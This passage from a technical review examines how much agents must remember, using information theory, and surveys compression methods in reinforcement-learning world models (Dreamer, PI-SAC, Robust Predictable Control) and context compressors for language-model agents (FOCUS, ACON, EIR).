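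Let ε be the most that the agent loses in either environment, compared with the best policy for that environment. If it takes a wrong action at the fork with probability w, it loses at least ρ · dᵗ · g · w. Therefore

w ≤ η, where η = ε/(ρ dᵗ g).

In the first environment, the agent takes an action that suits that environment with probability at least 1 − η. In the second, it takes one of those same actions with probability at most η. The fork looks the same in both, so only the agent's memory can account for the difference. Yamin and colleagues express the result using the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event. The distance between the distributions of memory at the fork must be at least 1 − 2η. (If the agent reaches the fork at different times in the two environments, each has its own η, and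 the bound is 1 minus their sum.)

Yamin and colleagues don't convert this distance into bits, but Fano's inequality, a standard link between errors and entropy, makes that easy. Suppose the two environments are equally likely among arrivals at the fork. An observer who sees only the agent's action can guess the environment that the action suits, and will be wrong with probability at most η. By Fano's inequality, the observer's remaining uncertainty is at most h(η) bits, as long as η is no more than ½. The action depends on the environment only through the memory, so by the data processing inequality

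I(environment; M) ≥ 1 − h(η).

Suppose ρ = 0.8, dᵗ = 0.9 and g = 0.5, so that η = ε/0.36.

| Loss allowed, ε | Wrong action at the fork, η | Total variation distance, at least | Bits about the environment, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0036 | 1% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.018 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.036 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.09 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.18 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The required information falls quickly at first as the allowed error grows. An agent that is allowed to be wrong one time in twenty needs less than three-quarters of a bit. No general argument could raise the figures in the last column for a given η, because a memory that records the wrong environment with probability η carries exactly 1 − h(η) bits. Such a memory is the same kind of soft encoder that the bottleneck produces at a finite β.

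Discounting weakens the memory requirement for distant decisions. With d = 0.99, a decision 230 steps away counts for a tenth as much as one the agent faces now, so the same loss allows ten times as many wrong choices. An agent judged on discounted reward may be nearly optimal even if it forgets something it will need much later.

With more environments, the agent needs more bits. If N environments are equally likely and each calls for its own action at the fork, Fano's inequality gives

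I(environment; M) ≥ log₂ N − h(η) − η log₂(N − 1).

For 16 environments and an error rate of 5%, the memory must hold at least 3.5 of the 4 bits that identify the environment.

*Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) uses a similar argument for bandit problems, in which an agent learns the reward of each of K options only by trying it. Half the options belong to a hidden set. The agent plays in batches and can carry only a fixed number of bits from one batch to the next. The paper proves that the number of bits the agent must learn about the hidden set to keep regret low grows in proportion to K. Since the memory has to carry these bits, the number of batches multiplied by the memory size must also grow at least in proportion to K.

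### The fork experiment

Yamin and colleagues built a small gridworld in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The goal specifies which arm's end the agent must reach. In one environment the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent gets 1 point for reaching the correct end and nothing for the wrong one, and it loses 0.01 points for each step. An agent that always takes the same action at the fork for a given goal can succeed in only one of the two environments, or half the time overall.

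They trained each kind of agent eight times. They then fitted a simple classifier to identify the environment from the agent's internal state at the fork, and a small network to predict the next cell from that state and the agent's action.

| Agent | Success rate | Environment identified on later visits | Error in predicting the next cell | Error of always guessing the commonest cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
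| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Last three observations and the actions between them | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent network that sees states | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent network that sees states and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |
| No memory, but told the environment | 100% | – | 0% | 50% |
| Recurrent network, told the environment | 78% | – | 0% | 52% |

The agent without memory did worse than it would have by always making the same choice at the fork. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals, which often left it hesitating at the fork until time ran out. Memory helped, but it doesn't explain all the differences in success. The recurrent network that saw states and actions did equally well whether or not it was told which environment it was in, so its failures probably came more from training difficulties than from missing information.

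On the first visit to the fork, the classifier was no better than chance for any of the four agents that had to infer the environment, because nothing in the corridor reveals it. The experiment therefore doesn't quite test the theorem. The best policy for each environment passes the fork only once, so an agent that met the theorem's condition would have to know the environment on its first arrival. No agent can know this, so each has at least one environment in which its average loss is at least half the loss from a wrong turn, which is more than the theorem allows. The classifier's results on later visits do show that agents with a memory store the evidence from a first attempt.

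For a second theorem, about prediction, Yamin and colleagues assume that the memory contains enough to estimate the values of a set of one-step goals, which reward the agent according to the next state. They prove that two histories with the same memory must then lead to similar next states after the same action, so the memory determines an approximate model of what each action does next. This conclusion follows largely from the assumption. An agent that succeeds at the original goals must have a memory that separates environments that need different actions, but that memory need not contain enough to predict every transition.

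### Surplus and untested distinctions

These theorems set a minimum for what an agent's memory must distinguish but don't require the agent to discard anything else, so an agent that stores its whole history satisfies all of them. Nayebi proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests have equivalent memories, up to relabelling, but only by assuming that neither memory contains surplus distinctions.

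The minimum also depends on the tests. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep a distinction that its goals never test.

Nayebi proves two further results. If the tests fall into separate blocks, the memory must keep what each block requires, which Nayebi calls informational modularity. If the world can be in different regimes, and the right bet on a test in one regime is the wrong bet in another, the memory must distinguish the regimes. Nayebi likens the variables that do this to functional primitives of emotion. These descriptions are ambitious, because the proofs show only that the distinctions exist somewhere in the memory. A memory that encoded all the blocks together in a single number would satisfy the first result, and one that stored the regime like any other fact would satisfy the second.

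## How is the trade-off trained into neural-network agents, and does it help?

The theorems about nearly optimal agents don't require an agent to forget anything. A designer who wants a neural network to discard what it doesn't need can add a penalty for memory to the training loss. But nobody can calculate the mutual information between a network's memory and a stream of camera images, so designers train on provable upper or lower bounds that they can estimate from data.

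### Replacing mutual information with bounds

The probabilities for the morning sky all fit in a small table. But a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, takes 98,304 bits, so a table of all such images would need 2^98,304 rows. An agent's records contain only a tiny sample of these images, and almost never the same one twice.

Part of the calculation is still easy, because the network is the rule p(t|x). Given an image, it outputs a distribution over summaries, usually a mean and a spread for each of several numbers. The missing parts are p(t), the frequency of each summary over all images, and p(y|t), the correct forecast from a summary. The algorithm for small tables replaced these with guesses r(t) and q(y|t), and could compute the best guesses exactly. *Variational* bounds use the same two guesses, but a network has to learn them.

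For the compression term,

I(X;T) = average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t)) − D(p(t)‖r(t)).

The last divergence is never negative, so leaving it out gives an upper bound:

I(X;T) ≤ average of D(p(t|x)‖r(t)).

Here r is the *reference distribution*. The light-or-dark note keeps 1 bit about the sky. If the reference gives light mornings a probability of 80% when the true probability is 50%, the bound is 1.32 bits.

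For the prediction term, a *decoder* q forecasts Y from the summary:

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|t).

The gap is the average divergence between the correct forecast and the decoder's. If the decoder forecasts rain with probability 0.3 after a light sky and 0.7 after a dark one, instead of the correct 0.2 and 0.8, the bound is 0.241 bits instead of 0.278. For images, nobody knows H(Y). It can be left out of the training loss because it doesn't depend on the summary, but the loss can then be used only to rank summaries, not to measure how many bits about Y they hold.

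A decoder for images has to forecast every pixel. A *contrastive classifier* has an easier task. It receives a summary and K possible futures, one of which really followed while the rest come from elsewhere in the records, and it gives each a probability of being the real one. The position of the real future is a random choice with an entropy of log K. The futures by themselves reveal nothing about that position, so the classifier can identify it only through the link between the summary and the real future, which carries I(T;Y) bits. Therefore

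I(T;Y) ≥ log K + average of log (probability given to the real future).

The right side is at most log K. With K = 256 candidates, a perfect classifier gives a lower bound of 8 bits on the memory's information about the future, even if the memory holds 8,000.

An upper bound guarantees that a memory keeps no more than a certain amount of information about the past, and a lower bound guarantees that it carries at least a certain amount about the future. A high upper bound doesn't show that the memory keeps a lot, because the reference may fit badly, and a low lower bound doesn't show that it carries little, because the decoder may be weak. So a classifier's failure to find a face in an agent's memory doesn't prove that the agent has forgotten the face. The guarantees also apply to averages over the true distribution, which a designer has to estimate from samples, and they limit only the amount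 of information, not what it is about.

### Dreamer pays for what is new in each image

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, introduced Dreamer, an agent that learns to control simulated bodies from images. Its memory s_t is the state of a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions. The agent computes s_t from its previous memory, its last action and the new image o_t. It learns its behaviour by simulating 15 steps ahead in the world model, without having to generate images. The world model's training maximises, summed over time,

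log q(o_t|s_t) + log q(r_t|s_t) − b · D(p(s_t|s_{t−1},a_{t−1},o_t)‖q(s_t|s_{t−1},a_{t−1})).

The first two terms are decoders for the image and the reward r_t. The third compares the memory after the agent sees the image with a prediction made beforehand. This prediction is the reference distribution, so the third term penalizes the memory only for what is new in each image. Hafner and colleagues explain that this encourages the model to reuse information from earlier images and so to learn long-term dependencies.

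The Dreamer paper derives its loss from the information bottleneck, with the images and rewards as the relevant variable. Its weight b multiplies the compression term, so b corresponds to 1/β. However, the agent computes its memory from the same images that the relevant variable contains. Any information the memory keeps about the recorded sequence is therefore also information about the relevant variable, and the exact objective reduces to (1 − b) times the information kept. Dreamer uses b = 1 for its main control tasks, which makes the exact objective zero whatever the memory keeps.

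Training still narrows the gaps in the two bounds, which favours a memory from which a simple decoder can reconstruct the images and whose next value the model can predict. This may be a sensible goal, but it isn't a trade-off between memory and prediction. The penalty also applies only above 3 nats (about 4.3 bits) per step.

On 20 tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, Dreamer averaged 823 after 5 million steps. The best earlier agent without a world model, D4PG, averaged 786 after 100 million. PlaNet averaged 333 after 5 million. It learns the same kind of world model as Dreamer but plans its actions step by step, so the difference between their scores comes from how they choose actions, not from how they compress.

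Hafner and colleagues also compared three training targets for the memory. Reconstructing pixels worked best on most tasks, a contrastive classifier solved about half of the tasks, and predicting rewards alone was not enough. These experiments varied what the memory had to predict but kept the same penalty on storing information, so they are evidence that the prediction target matters, not that compression helps.

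### Compressing the prediction of the future

In 2020, Lee, Fischer and colleagues, in *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL*, varied the price itself. Their agent, PI-SAC, adds a second training task to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method. X consists of recent images and the actions that the agent took next, and Y of the images and rewards that followed. The second task learns a summary Z that minimises

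c · I(X;Z|Y) − I(Y;Z).

The *residual information*, I(X;Z|Y), is the part of the summary's information about X that the future doesn't contain. For the golden mean process, it is the 0.667 bits that an observer must store but can't recover from later symbols. Because the network computes Z from X alone, I(X;Z|Y) equals I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z), so the task is the ordinary bottleneck with β = 1 + 1/c. Lee and colleagues usually set c to 0.01, which made one bit about the future worth 101 bits of memory. They bounded the residual information with a reference distribution that depends on the future, and I(Y;Z) with a contrastive classifier.

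The agent doesn't use Z to choose its actions. The second task shares its image-processing layers with the part of the agent that estimates the value of actions, and compression can affect behaviour only by changing those layers. The experiments therefore test compression as an aid to training, not as a limit on what the agent can remember.

The table gives scores on four of the nine tasks after 100,000 steps, compared with three other agents that learn from images.

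| Task | PI-SAC | CURL | DrQ | SLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 816 | 582 | 759 | 305 |
| Run (two-legged "cheetah") | 460 | 299 | 344 | 344 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 758 | 538 | 601 | 305 |
| Walk | 514 | 403 | 612 | 541 |

PI-SAC came first on most tasks, though DrQ was ahead on walking at this stage. But the agents differ in network size and other details, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference in scores is due to prediction or compression.

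Adding only the predictive task to plain SAC greatly improved learning on the pole and cheetah tasks but had little effect on reaching. Lee and colleagues also replaced the future images in Y with slightly shifted copies of the past ones, but still had the network predict rewards. This version did worse at every level of compression they tried, so predicting the future helps whether or not the summary is compressed.

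To test compression, they varied c between 0 and 1. Moderate compression made learning faster and more stable, but too much did harm. On the cheetah task, the residual information was about 947 nats with no penalty, 6 nats at the best setting (c = 0.01), and close to zero at c = 1. The 947-nat figure may be an overestimate if it comes from the training bound, because without the penalty nothing trains the reference distribution to match the true frequencies. The contrastive classifier only compares candidates with one another.

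They ran each setting five times. For the pole task, they switched off the random image shifts they normally use in training to make the benefit of compression more visible, so the benefit there is probably smaller in the full system.

Compression also helped when a network trained on one task was frozen and used to learn another. The effect was large from balancing a pole to swinging it up and from standing to walking, but small from walking to standing. Training a complete new agent was still more efficient than reusing the frozen network.

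### Charging only for what the agent failed to predict

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, put the bottleneck between what the agent sees and what it does. An encoder φ turns the current state s_t into a representation z_t, and the policy chooses its action from z_t alone. A model m predicts the next representation from the present one and the action. At each step, the agent gets its usual reward minus λ times the information cost

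log φ(z_{t+1}|s_{t+1}) − log m(z_{t+1}|z_t,a_t).

Suppose the encoder gives the next representation a probability of 0.9. If the model gives it 0.8, the penalty is 0.17 bits, and if the model gives it only 0.1, the penalty is 3.17 bits. An ordinary bottleneck compares the encoder with a fixed reference instead. If that reference gives the representation a probability of 1/16, the penalty is 3.85 bits every time the representation appears, even when it is entirely predictable. The designer sets a budget of bits per episode, and training adjusts λ to meet it.

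The agent can also save bits by choosing situations where its model is accurate. In a driving simulation, compressed policies overtook fewer cars and stayed farther behind the car ahead, because driving close to other cars requires precise information about them. Here too, the agent makes its future easier to predict instead of learning more about it.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared their method with other bottlenecks on the same budget. With 0.3 bits per observation on a simulated walking task, the results were:

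| Method | Reference distribution | Information cost in the reward? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Predictable Control | Predicted from the last step | Yes | 3,562 |
| Bottleneck with a recurrent network | Not predicted | Yes | 1,978 |
| Bottleneck that penalises the policy's choices | Fixed | Yes | About 530 |
| Standard bottleneck | Fixed | No | About 530 |

The third method differs from the first only in lacking the predicted reference, so prediction accounts for the difference of about 3,000 points between them. The comparison doesn't show that compression raises reward, since all four methods use compression. Eysenbach and colleagues say the main limitation of policies that use few bits is lower reward on the training task.

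Compression helped when conditions changed after training. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, compressed policies coped better than uncompressed ones with a heavier body, a more slippery surface and deliberately disturbed observations. In two other tasks, some observations were deleted and the agent used its own predictions in their place. It did better than agents that had learned a predictive model separately, although all the agents performed similarly when no observations were missing.

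These results are weaker evidence about memory than they may seem. The encoder computes z_t from the current state alone, so the past affects the penalty on z_t but not its content. The 0.3-bit figure also excludes whatever the model had already predicted, so z_t can hold much more than that.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a policy with a budget of C nats loses at most R√(C/2) if it has to act without observations, where R is the highest possible total reward. Once C reaches 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, the bound guarantees nothing because it allows a loss of R. An agent that uses 0.3 bits per observation reaches 2.9 bits after about ten observations.

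### Do networks compress without being penalised?

If ordinary training already made networks discard irrelevant information, designers might not need any of these penalties. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that it does. They trained small classifiers and estimated that the layers first gained information about the correct label, then lost information about the input. They credited this second phase for the networks' ability to generalise to new data.

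Saxe and colleagues disputed this in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). They found the second phase mainly in networks whose units have outputs that level off at both extremes, and not in networks with the more common rectified linear units. Networks without the phase could still generalise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the paper's public review that networks with rectified linear units do compress if one estimates the information properly.

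In a network with no noise and continuous units, I(X;T) is typically either infinite or constant throughout training. The early experiments got changing values by rounding each unit's output into bins. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy conclude in their review that such estimates reflect how tightly a layer clusters similar inputs rather than how much information it loses.

Dreamer, PI-SAC and Robust Predictable Control add noise and an explicit penalty, so their bounds are meaningful whichever side of the dispute is right. Nothing in the dispute justifies assuming that an agent trained without a penalty has forgotten what it doesn't need. Saxe and colleagues also found that a network can lose information about the irrelevant part of its input while its total information about the input grows. So the total number of bits in an agent's memory is a poor guide to whether the agent has discarded what it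 doesn't need.

### Distractions that are easy to predict

A video playing behind a robot may be predictable but irrelevant to the robot's task, like the blind that followed a 32-day rota. *StarWM* (2026) tests the effect of backgrounds on DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, using images of simple shapes. When there was no background and the shape was in a fixed position, probes recovered the shape's relevant attributes from the memory with 100% accuracy, even 15 steps into a simulated future. The probes became less accurate as the background became more complex. *StarWM* attributes this to the reconstruction loss, which makes the network use capacity on the background.

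Penalizing memory more heavily doesn't solve this problem. A fully predictable background, like the rota, is worth keeping at any β above 1, and a heavier penalty removes less predictable details first. The designer has to change the relevant variable instead.

One way to train the trade-off is to limit what the network has to predict. *Segment to Focus* (2026) studies networks that watch videos and infer a code for the action taken between images. When the loss covered the whole image, the network reproduced the background video and camera shake accurately, so the code had to contain information about them. Restricting the loss to the parts of the image selected by a mask stopped the network from modelling these distractions. This removes the useless detail, but someone has to decide what belongs in the mask.

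*Contrastive World Models* (2026) compares three training targets on three control tasks with moving distractions. A contrastive objective based on patches of future images matched or beat Dreamer on two of the tasks. A method that predicts its own future representations, also without reconstructing images, barely improved on any of them. The paper suggests that this method can satisfy its objective by encoding the motion of the distractions. Dropping pixel reconstruction is therefore not enough to make a memory ignore moving distractions.

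Another approach divides the memory into what the agent can control and what it can't. *CF-JEPA* (2026) assumes that distractions are in the uncontrollable part. That assumption holds for a background video, but in Rakelly and colleagues' game the agent needs to track the falling fruit, which it can't control either.

In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) replace Dreamer's pixel reconstruction with the requirement that each memory state be enough to predict the reward and the next memory state. They also put a fixed limit on the memory's capacity, and report the best results so far on the Distracting Control Suite, a set of control tasks with visual distractions. Because the method changes both the training target and the capacity, we can't tell from its overall score how much the limit contributed. Lee and colleagues'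 experiment varied only the penalty on memory, so it is more direct evidence about compression.

### World models built for a task

A more ambitious goal is a memory that holds everything a task needs and nothing else. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats the world as a network of separate factors that influence one another and the reward. It defines the required factors as those that affect the reward directly, plus those that affect these factors one step earlier.

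Read literally, this definition can leave out things that affect the agent's future reward. Suppose a lamp gives a reward when lit, a switch controls the lamp, and the agent needs a key to reach the switch. The definition includes the lamp and the switch but not the key.

The method adds a mask to DreamerV3, with a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the memory. Training favours masks that keep information about the task description and let the network predict rewards, and it penalises the sum of the mask's values. The agent also explores in ways that make hidden factors easier to tell apart. For example, it can lift two cubes to find out which is heavier.

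Feng and colleagues report that the masked memories match the true variables of the tasks and help agents learn new tasks from less data. However, the penalty reduces only the number of coordinates in use, and a single coordinate can hold many bits. The unmasked memory must still reconstruct the images, so the penalty reduces only the part of it that the policy can use.

Kim compares such designs by placing them on a spectrum from faithful reconstruction to task-relevant compression. Models that reconstruct every pixel are at one end. They are followed by models that predict an abstract representation of the future, and then by models that keep only what determines the value of actions, such as the game-playing program MuZero. Models of cause and effect are near the other end. Kim does not measure how many bits any of these models keeps, so the order reflects what they are designed to keep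 more than what they do keep.

The more useful part of Kim's proposal is to test each memory for the job it is supposed to do. Kim suggests tests in which objects disappear from view or a cue becomes relevant only later, because accurate short-term prediction doesn't show that an agent can keep track of a hidden object. Testing whether the agent can plan with its memory (control sufficiency) requires looking at its actual choices, because a probe can show only that the memory contains the right information.

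### Choosing the price and keeping rare details

No single penalty weight suits every agent. Hafner and colleagues used a penalty ten times weaker for Atari games and three-dimensional mazes than for their main control tasks. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, an intermediate setting worked best. A fixed limit on the number of bits, as in Robust Predictable Control, is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but the designer still has to find out how many bits the task needs.

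Even with a well-chosen weight on compression, a bound can reward the wrong details. When Lee and colleagues trained PI-SAC to reach a target without shifting the images, the summary recorded the target's position but not that of the agent's arm. Because the target stays in place during an episode and moves between episodes, the contrastive classifier could pick out the real future from the target alone. That was enough to reach the maximum score of log K, so recording the arm as well could not improve it. Random shifts of a few pixels fixed the problem in this task, because the classifier then needed more than the target's position.

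Reconstruction has the opposite weakness, since every pixel adds to the loss. In a 64-by-64 image, a ball of four pixels is about 0.1% of the picture, so a network can reconstruct the image well while leaving out the ball.

Rare events are a problem for any objective that counts bits. Suppose a warning light comes on one day in a thousand, and the agent loses 1,000 points if it ignores it. The light has an entropy of 0.011 bits a day, so it can't add more than that to the predictive information, while the blind's 32-day rota adds 5 bits. An agent without enough memory for both will keep the rota, although it would lose nothing by forgetting the rota and an average of one point a day by forgetting the light. Measuring the loss by regret would reverse this choice, once the agent knows the penalty for ignoring the light.

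## What should a language-model agent keep when its history is compressed?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose each action, carries out the action and adds the result to a running record. The record holds the model's reasoning, its calls to tools such as a search engine or a file editor, and whatever the tools return. The text the model reads before each step is its *context*, which has a maximum length. The computation needed to read the record grows faster than the record's length, and models tend to make worse decisions when the few relevant lines are scattered among thousands of irrelevant ones.

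Designers therefore add a *compressor*, usually another call to a language model, which replaces the record with a shorter version whenever the record exceeds a set length. The agent's memory M is then a piece of text. Each compression starts from the previous one's output, so a later compressor can't restore a detail that an earlier one dropped, although the agent can sometimes recover it by calling the tool again. Many designers rent the model from a company and can't retrain it, so they can't use the training penalties used for Dreamer or PI-SAC and can control only the text the model gets.

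### Keeping the steps that affect the future

Dixit, Bastos and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, apply the information bottleneck to this choice. They divide the history h into *spans*, each made up of one piece of reasoning, the action it led to and the result. Their compressor keeps or drops whole spans and never rewrites them, so it can't damage a tool call by cutting out part of it. For a task g, they aim to minimise

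I(h;M|g) − β I(M;Y|g),

where Y is everything the agent will go on to do. The history determines which spans survive, so the first term is just the entropy of M, and they replace it with a limit on the number of tokens. The information lost about Y is again an average divergence between forecasts.

A history of 30 spans has about a billion subsets, too many to compare. Dixit and colleagues instead score each span s by how much the forecast changes when they remove it:

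U(s) = D(p(Y|h,g)‖p(Y|h without s,g)).

The average of this score is I(s;Y|the other spans,g), the information about the future that only this span provides. The compressor would keep the set of spans that fits within the limit and has the highest total score.

Adding up scores works only if the spans interact little. Suppose two spans contain the same password, which provides 10 bits of information about the agent's next action. Removing either span changes nothing, so both score zero, but removing both loses all 10 bits. The total can also be too high. Suppose each of two spans holds a random binary digit, and the next action depends on whether the digits match. Together the spans carry 1 bit about the action, but either one alone carries none, so removing either loses the whole bit. Each span therefore scores 1 bit, for a total of 2.

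Dixit and colleagues assume that such interactions stay below a fixed size. They argue that the resulting error becomes negligible in long tasks because the kept spans contain more information about the future when more steps remain. But if the token limit is fixed, it caps the total information in those spans, so their information about the future must eventually stop growing. The argument therefore doesn't show that the error becomes negligible in long tasks.

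### Estimating the effect from sampled plans

Even a single score is hard to compute, because it requires the probabilities of whole future trajectories with and without the span. FOCUS uses a second language model, the draft model, to write several short plans for the rest of the task and cite the spans that each step depends on. A span's estimated score is the fraction of plans that cite it.

Dixit and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that the divergence caused by dropping a set of spans is at most

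m_max × (probability that the future needs at least one of them),

where m_max limits how much the loss can distort a future that uses those spans. The bound justifies dropping spans that are rarely needed. It doesn't rank the rest, since a span that most futures need may be easy to look up again, while a rarely needed one may prevent a serious mistake.

By default, FOCUS samples three plans and keeps spans with a score of at least 0.3, so a citation from one plan is enough to keep a span. A span needed in 20% of possible futures has a 51% chance of getting no citation. The theorem about how many plans suffice gives no guarantee at this setting, because its bound on the probability of failure is above 1 even for a single span. The choice is often clearer in practice, though. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated payment, music and other apps, all three plans or none of them cited about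 92% of spans.

In a direct check on 60 compressions, the spans chosen from plans largely overlapped with those chosen by estimating the divergences. The overlap was 0.85 and 0.90 on two benchmarks, where 1 means the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger. The rank correlations between the two methods' decisions were only 0.39 and 0.48.

Plans also tend to leave out failures. A plan for logging in doesn't need to cite a password that didn't work, but without a record of the attempt, the agent may repeat it. FOCUS therefore has an optional second check, in which the draft model searches the uncited spans for any whose loss could lead to repeated mistakes.

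In *ACON*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had already proposed a compressor that learns written instructions from its failures, in one or two stages. The table compares both methods with simpler ones on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, was both agent and compressor.

| Method | AppWorld: tasks solved | AppWorld: peak context (thousand tokens) | OfficeBench: tasks solved | OfficeBench: peak context (thousand tokens) |
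|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 56.0% | 9.9 | 76.8% | 7.3 |
| Keep only the latest steps | 45.8% | 6.7 | 67.4% | 4.0 |
| General instruction to summarise | 43.5% | 6.9 | 71.6% | 4.4 |
| ACON, first stage | 51.2% | 7.2 | 74.7% | 4.9 |
| ACON, both stages | 56.5% | 7.3 | 72.6% | 4.5 |
| FOCUS, plans only | 56.5% | 6.5 | 78.9% | 3.8 |
| FOCUS, with the second check | 64.9% | 8.4 | 77.9% | 4.2 |

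The second check made a large difference on AppWorld, where failed attempts matter, but almost none on OfficeBench. OfficeBench has roughly 100 tasks, so FOCUS's lead over no compression there is about two tasks. The figures for the other methods match those in the ACON paper exactly, which suggests that Dixit and colleagues took them from there and didn't rerun those agents alongside their own. On OfficeBench, the success rate rose from 71.6% with one plan to 77.9% with three, then fell to 74.7% with five or ten, even though more plans should give better estimates. Differences of this size may be mostly noise.

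### What the agent would do and what it should do

The agent with the full history solved 56.0% of the AppWorld tasks, while the compressed agent, FOCUS, solved 64.9%. If the comparison is sound, the compressed agent did better because it behaved differently from the original.

FOCUS's stated objective can't account for such an improvement, because its relevant variable is the agent's own future behaviour, including its mistakes. Suppose an agent has to pay a $40 bill, and an old message about a $400 bill misleads it into paying the wrong amount half the time. Without the message, it would pay the right amount 99% of the time. The message scores about 2.3 bits because it causes these mistakes, so the objective favours keeping it. A measure based on regret would favour dropping it.

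The objective also measures what an ideal observer could forecast from the kept spans, but the agent has to act on them. A language model can fail to use a fact in its context, so spans that are sufficient for the observer may not be sufficient for the agent.

The plans are a more useful guide to what the agent should keep than the objective is. The draft model cites what the remaining work requires, and a sensible plan for paying $40 wouldn't cite the message about $400. So FOCUS may beat the uncompressed agent because its estimate differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate. Dixit and colleagues attribute the gain to a less cluttered context, which fits this explanation, but they don't test it separately.

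### Learning what to keep from failures

Kang and colleagues put success into the objective itself. Their compressor should maximise

average reward − λ × average cost of the context.

Rewarding the compressor for task success measures a memory by the decisions it supports, so it doesn't train the compressor to preserve the agent's mistakes. But the reward arrives only at the end of a task and doesn't identify which missing detail caused a failure.

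ACON therefore runs the agent on training tasks with and without compression and collects the tasks that the agent solved only without compression. Another language model compares the two runs of each task, describes what the compressor lost, and uses these descriptions to rewrite the compressor's instructions, or *guideline*. In an optional second stage, a language model identifies which information the agent used in successful compressed runs and revises the guideline to shorten the compressor's output accordingly.

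On AppWorld, the success rate was 43.5% with a general instruction and 56.5% with the two stages, about the same as without compression. On a task that required answers to eight questions at once, the second stage lowered exact matches from 37.3% to 33.5%. Kang and colleagues recommend the second stage for repetitive records but not for tasks that depend on precise facts. Smaller agents gained more from compression. Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, improved from 25.6% to 33.9% on AppWorld.

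Comparing successes and failures gives limited information because an agent can succeed with its full history and fail with a compressed one by chance. If it solves a task 80% of the time either way, this will happen in 16% of pairs of runs, and the language model comparing them will look for a compression error that doesn't exist. When Kang and colleagues gave the model only the failed runs, the success rate after the first stage was 50.6% instead of 51.2%, so the successful runs added little.

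### Counting the distinctions a task requires

Neither method starts from a calculation of how much the agent needs to remember. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, define that amount for tasks in which every step has a single correct output. Two histories belong to the same group if, for every possible sequence of future inputs, they call for the same outputs. If there are N groups, the *Execution Information Requirement* (EIR) is

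EIR = log₂ N bits.

An agent whose memory merges two groups of histories must give a wrong output for at least one of them on some future input. An agent that remembers only which group its history belongs to can always give the right output, if it can carry out the computation. These groups resemble causal states, but they depend on the outputs a task requires rather than the futures a process makes likely.

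In the paper's example, an agent has explored a program with a bug in its handling of time zones. It now only has to name the file to edit and decide whether the corrected function should return an "aware" time, which includes a time zone, or a "naive" one, which doesn't. The agent could have reached this point through six different histories. The first two both call for the file dates.py and an aware time, so the agent can treat them alike. The third calls for the same file but a naive time, so the agent must keep it separate. The six histories lead to four different pairs of answers, so the EIR is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The umbrella agent that learned its threshold late also has an EIR of 2 bits, because each of the four skies calls for a different list of decisions.

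Unlike EIR, the bottleneck's measure of memory depends on how likely each answer is. Suppose one of the four pairs of answers is correct 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. With the correct pair as the relevant variable, the bottleneck's minimal sufficient statistic has the same four groups, but its entropy is only 0.24 bits, while the EIR is still 2 bits. An agent that remembered nothing and always gave the most common pair of answers would be right 97% of the time, which might be good enough in practice, but EIR, unlike the theorems about nearly optimal agents, allows no errors.

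The worst-case count has the advantage that it doesn't require knowing how likely each history is. It also gives a rare warning the same weight as a common message if the two require different outputs. But it gives the same weight to trivial distinctions that affect an output, and it doesn't account for how serious an error would be.

What an agent must keep depends heavily on what its later steps require. Suppose an agent has produced 16 numbers, each from 0 to 9,999. If the later steps require only the sum modulo 10,000, the agent can keep that one number, which takes 13.3 bits. If they may require any of the 16, the agent must keep them all, which takes 213 bits. A compressor without information about the later steps can't determine whether the sum is enough.

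### Restoring the missing result

Mehrotra and colleagues built artificial tasks to test whether missing information causes errors. Each step combines a new input with earlier results. Between steps, a control program clears the model's context and supplies only a fixed number of those results. The experimenters know what each step requires, so they can put back exactly what is missing.

In one task, the agent alternately stores values and recalls them. On recall steps where the required value was missing, four models gave the right answer as follows:

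| What the experimenters added | Accuracy on affected steps |
|---|---|
| The missing result | 100% |
| Nothing | 11.3% |
| An irrelevant value of equal length | 0% |

The extra text therefore can't explain the improvement. Adding an irrelevant value led to lower accuracy than adding nothing, perhaps because the models repeated whatever value they saw. The perfect score is not very surprising, since in a recall step the model only has to repeat the value that the experimenters have just restored. In a harder test, the models had to give the largest of several earlier results. Accuracy was 64% with nothing added, 71% with an irrelevant value and 100% with the missing one. The models could sometimes succeed without the missing value because it wasn't always the largest.

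Lost information can also cause errors long after the loss. In one run of 64 additions, 19 answers were wrong because an input was missing, and another 26 were wrong because the agent correctly added numbers that were already wrong.

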